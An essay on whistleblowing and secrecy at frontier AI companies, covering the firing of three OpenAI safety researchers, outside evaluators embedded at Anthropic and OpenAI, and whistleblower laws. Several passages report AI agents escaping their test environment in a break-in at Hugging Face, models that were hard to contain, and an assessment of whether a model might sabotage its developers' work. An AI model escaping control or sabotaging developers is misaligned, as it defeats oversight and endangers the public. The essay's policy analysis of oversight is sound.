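As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped the contracts that forbade criticism. Anonymous reporting has also become easier. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline, later in 2024. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the European Union's AI Office opened its own encrypted channel in November 2025. Neither channel leads to the independent expert organisation that the letter asked for.

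Current staff also criticise their employers more openly than they did in 2024. The three Anthropic researchers who backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 used their own names. Tobacco company scientists who did this in the 1960s would probably have lost their jobs.

No leading company seems to have accepted the request to protect people who publish confidential information when other channels have failed. This is understandable, because the employee would decide whether those channels had failed, and an anxious employee might judge badly. But the promise would be worthless if only the company could decide, so somebody independent would have to do it.

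### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

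The three researchers each give a different reason for their firing. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. He says in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't say what they were.

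Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. They also say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outsiders and kept his managers informed. According to the letter, Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and accidentally opened a sensitive email but reported this within minutes. The three deny leaking anything to the press.

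OpenAI also had reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

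Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want them, and so would a careful person who discusses sensitive work on a phone that might be stolen. Once the messages are deleted, nobody can read them to find out which it was.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that others broke every week, and the company may have enforced it against them because it had stopped trusting them. Staff who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal are safest avoiding all similar ones, including those OpenAI wants them to have. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That request is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, and the company could grant it without revealing anything about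 the dismissals.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI included METR in a new agreement.

Disputes like this one are hard for outsiders to judge because safety staff handle secrets every day, so a company can nearly always find a rule that a troublesome employee has broken. OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had only sent outside researchers a document for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she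 denies. Almost nobody can prove that a case like hers was retaliation, Sayidali and colleagues comment, and disproving it is equally hard.

### A warning that stayed inside

Employees can be free to warn their managers and still have no effect. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that in the letter they cited *The New York Times* for the claim that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

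Greg Casar of Texas, one of the legislators, had asked OpenAI about the break-in that summer, and the company's reply didn't mention these warnings. If the newspaper's account is right, two people had identified the weakness before the break-in and reported it through the proper channel, but Congress learned of their warnings from journalists.

California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but for several weeks ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had got out. No court has ruled on these allegations. But people outside the company could not check its assurances at the time, and the staff who could have contradicted them were bound by confidentiality.

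### Leaving and staying

Many employees who want to speak freely resign first. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, some with public warnings. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

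On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A departure can have a large effect. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks on a bipartisan Senate bill said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most are often the first to leave, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. If everyone who worries about extinction took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice a model behaving strangely and say so. What former employees know also goes out of date quickly, since someone who left in 2024 has never seen the models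 of 2026 being tested.

Bengio's advice makes more sense for people who can't speak openly about the risk in their current jobs. An employee who worries but stays silent still contributes to building the technology, and nobody trying to judge it can learn from what that employee knows.

People who stay can also talk to reporters. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some of these employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't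 make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back.

This is alarming if accurate, but a news story can't show how common the belief is. Reporters hear from people who want to talk, and worried people have more reason to talk. An anonymous staff survey run by someone outside the companies would be much better evidence, and it wouldn't reveal trade secrets.

### What outside evaluators may publish

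Companies have begun to give outsiders access to information the public can't see. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

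OpenAI described its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

If a company can remove passages, it could undo the right to publish by calling an embarrassing finding confidential. Evaluators can guard against this by telling readers when something is missing and whether it matters. METR's staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. In their *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, they tried to mark each place where their conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see. METR also read an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might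 sabotage its developers' work, and discussed the redactions in its published review (METR, 2026). However, in an earlier pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm some assumptions that its assessment depended on, and then couldn't publish all the answers.

A later case shows what the public can miss. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

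Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was probably true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader might have taken it to mean 1.3. We know about the difference only because METR was free to describe it. Brinsa's complaint that the public got the conclusion without the evidence is fair, but without METR the public would have had a vaguer conclusion and still no evidence.

The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic to be trusted with this job. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors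 whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

These are good reasons to want evaluators appointed or licensed by the government, but weaker reasons to dismiss what METR publishes now. An evaluator with no authority over a company can still inform people who have it. For example, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September about the Hugging Face break-in. The larger worry is that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may soften a report to keep its access without readers ever knowing.

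### What the law protects

The American Constitution protects speech from government restriction but not from private employers, most of whom can dismiss people without giving a reason. An employee who warns about AI therefore needs a specific law to protect them from retaliation.

California has a whistleblower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or making them sign away the right to report it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This would help in cases where nobody can prove the company's motive.

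The protection is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who stumbles on a problem may have none. The danger must also be large enough to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Extinction passes that test easily, but small accidents often come before large ones, and someone who had foreseen only the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. (The law also protects people who report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself.)

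Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. These rules also cover contractors and former staff. They protect someone who goes to the press if official reports have led to no proper action within a few months, or if the public faces an imminent danger. These protections come closest to what the right-to-warn letter asked for. But they apply to breaches of the law, so they may not help an employee who thinks a legal model is dangerous. It is also unclear how much they can help someone who works in San Francisco.

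Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger is far smaller than California's law requires. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress had passed none of these when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

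Suppose a safety researcher believes, on good evidence, that her company's next model could escape its control and kill many people, but the company has broken no law. The table shows whom she could tell with legal protection.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her managers | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The government | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | No |
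| The public | No | Probably not | No |

The bottom two rows matter most. These laws treat a warning as a tip for officials to investigate, which makes sense for a leaking chemical tank. But if officials don't understand the danger, or agree with a president who calls it a hoax, a researcher has nobody else she can safely tell. And if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 wouldn't protect those conversations, because METR isn't among the recipients it lists.

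### Which secrets are worth keeping

AI companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A company that spends billions on training a model won't do it again if a rival can copy the method for free. Thieves and foreign governments want the models, and every additional person with access gives them another way in. METR itself reported two notable security incidents in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive.

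Secrecy can also improve safety. If a careful company discovers a more powerful training method, a leak would pass it to less careful ones. Engineers may also write more frankly about a worrying test result if they don't expect their messages to reach the press.

Robert Merton thought the scientific norm of sharing findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property, so by his standard every trade secret is a breach. But applying the norm fully would mean publishing instructions for building the most powerful models, and those instructions are an information hazard. The norm is more useful for comparing kinds of secrecy.

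| What the company keeps back | Is there a good reason? | Does it breach the norm of sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models and training methods | Yes, theft and misuse | Yes, but sharing could be dangerous |
| Details of a weakness it hasn't repaired | Yes, until the repair | Only if the secrecy outlasts the repair |
| Results of safety tests | For some details | Yes |
| Staff's opinions about the danger | Hardly ever | No, because opinions aren't findings |

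Withholding the results of safety tests is the clearest breach. If a model has tried to escape from its test environment, other developers need to know so they can look for the same behaviour, and legislators so they can decide whether to act. The company can usually report the attempt without explaining how it trained the model or exactly which security hole the model used.

Mill's arguments against suppression are the better test for restrictions on opinions. OpenAI's old agreement would have stopped a former employee from criticising the company, even on the basis of published facts. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already protected the company's secrets. The old agreement added only the suppression of opinions, which is why it was so hard to defend once people knew about it.

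Real warnings often mix opinion with confidential information. "I think there is a 10 per cent chance that this kills everyone" is an opinion, and people may want to know what it is based on. If it is based on a confidential test, the employee can either give the opinion without the evidence and sound like a crank, or reveal the evidence and lose the job. An evaluator with access to the same test could help by publicly confirming that the evidence exists and how strong it is. This works only if the employee can talk to the evaluator without fear.
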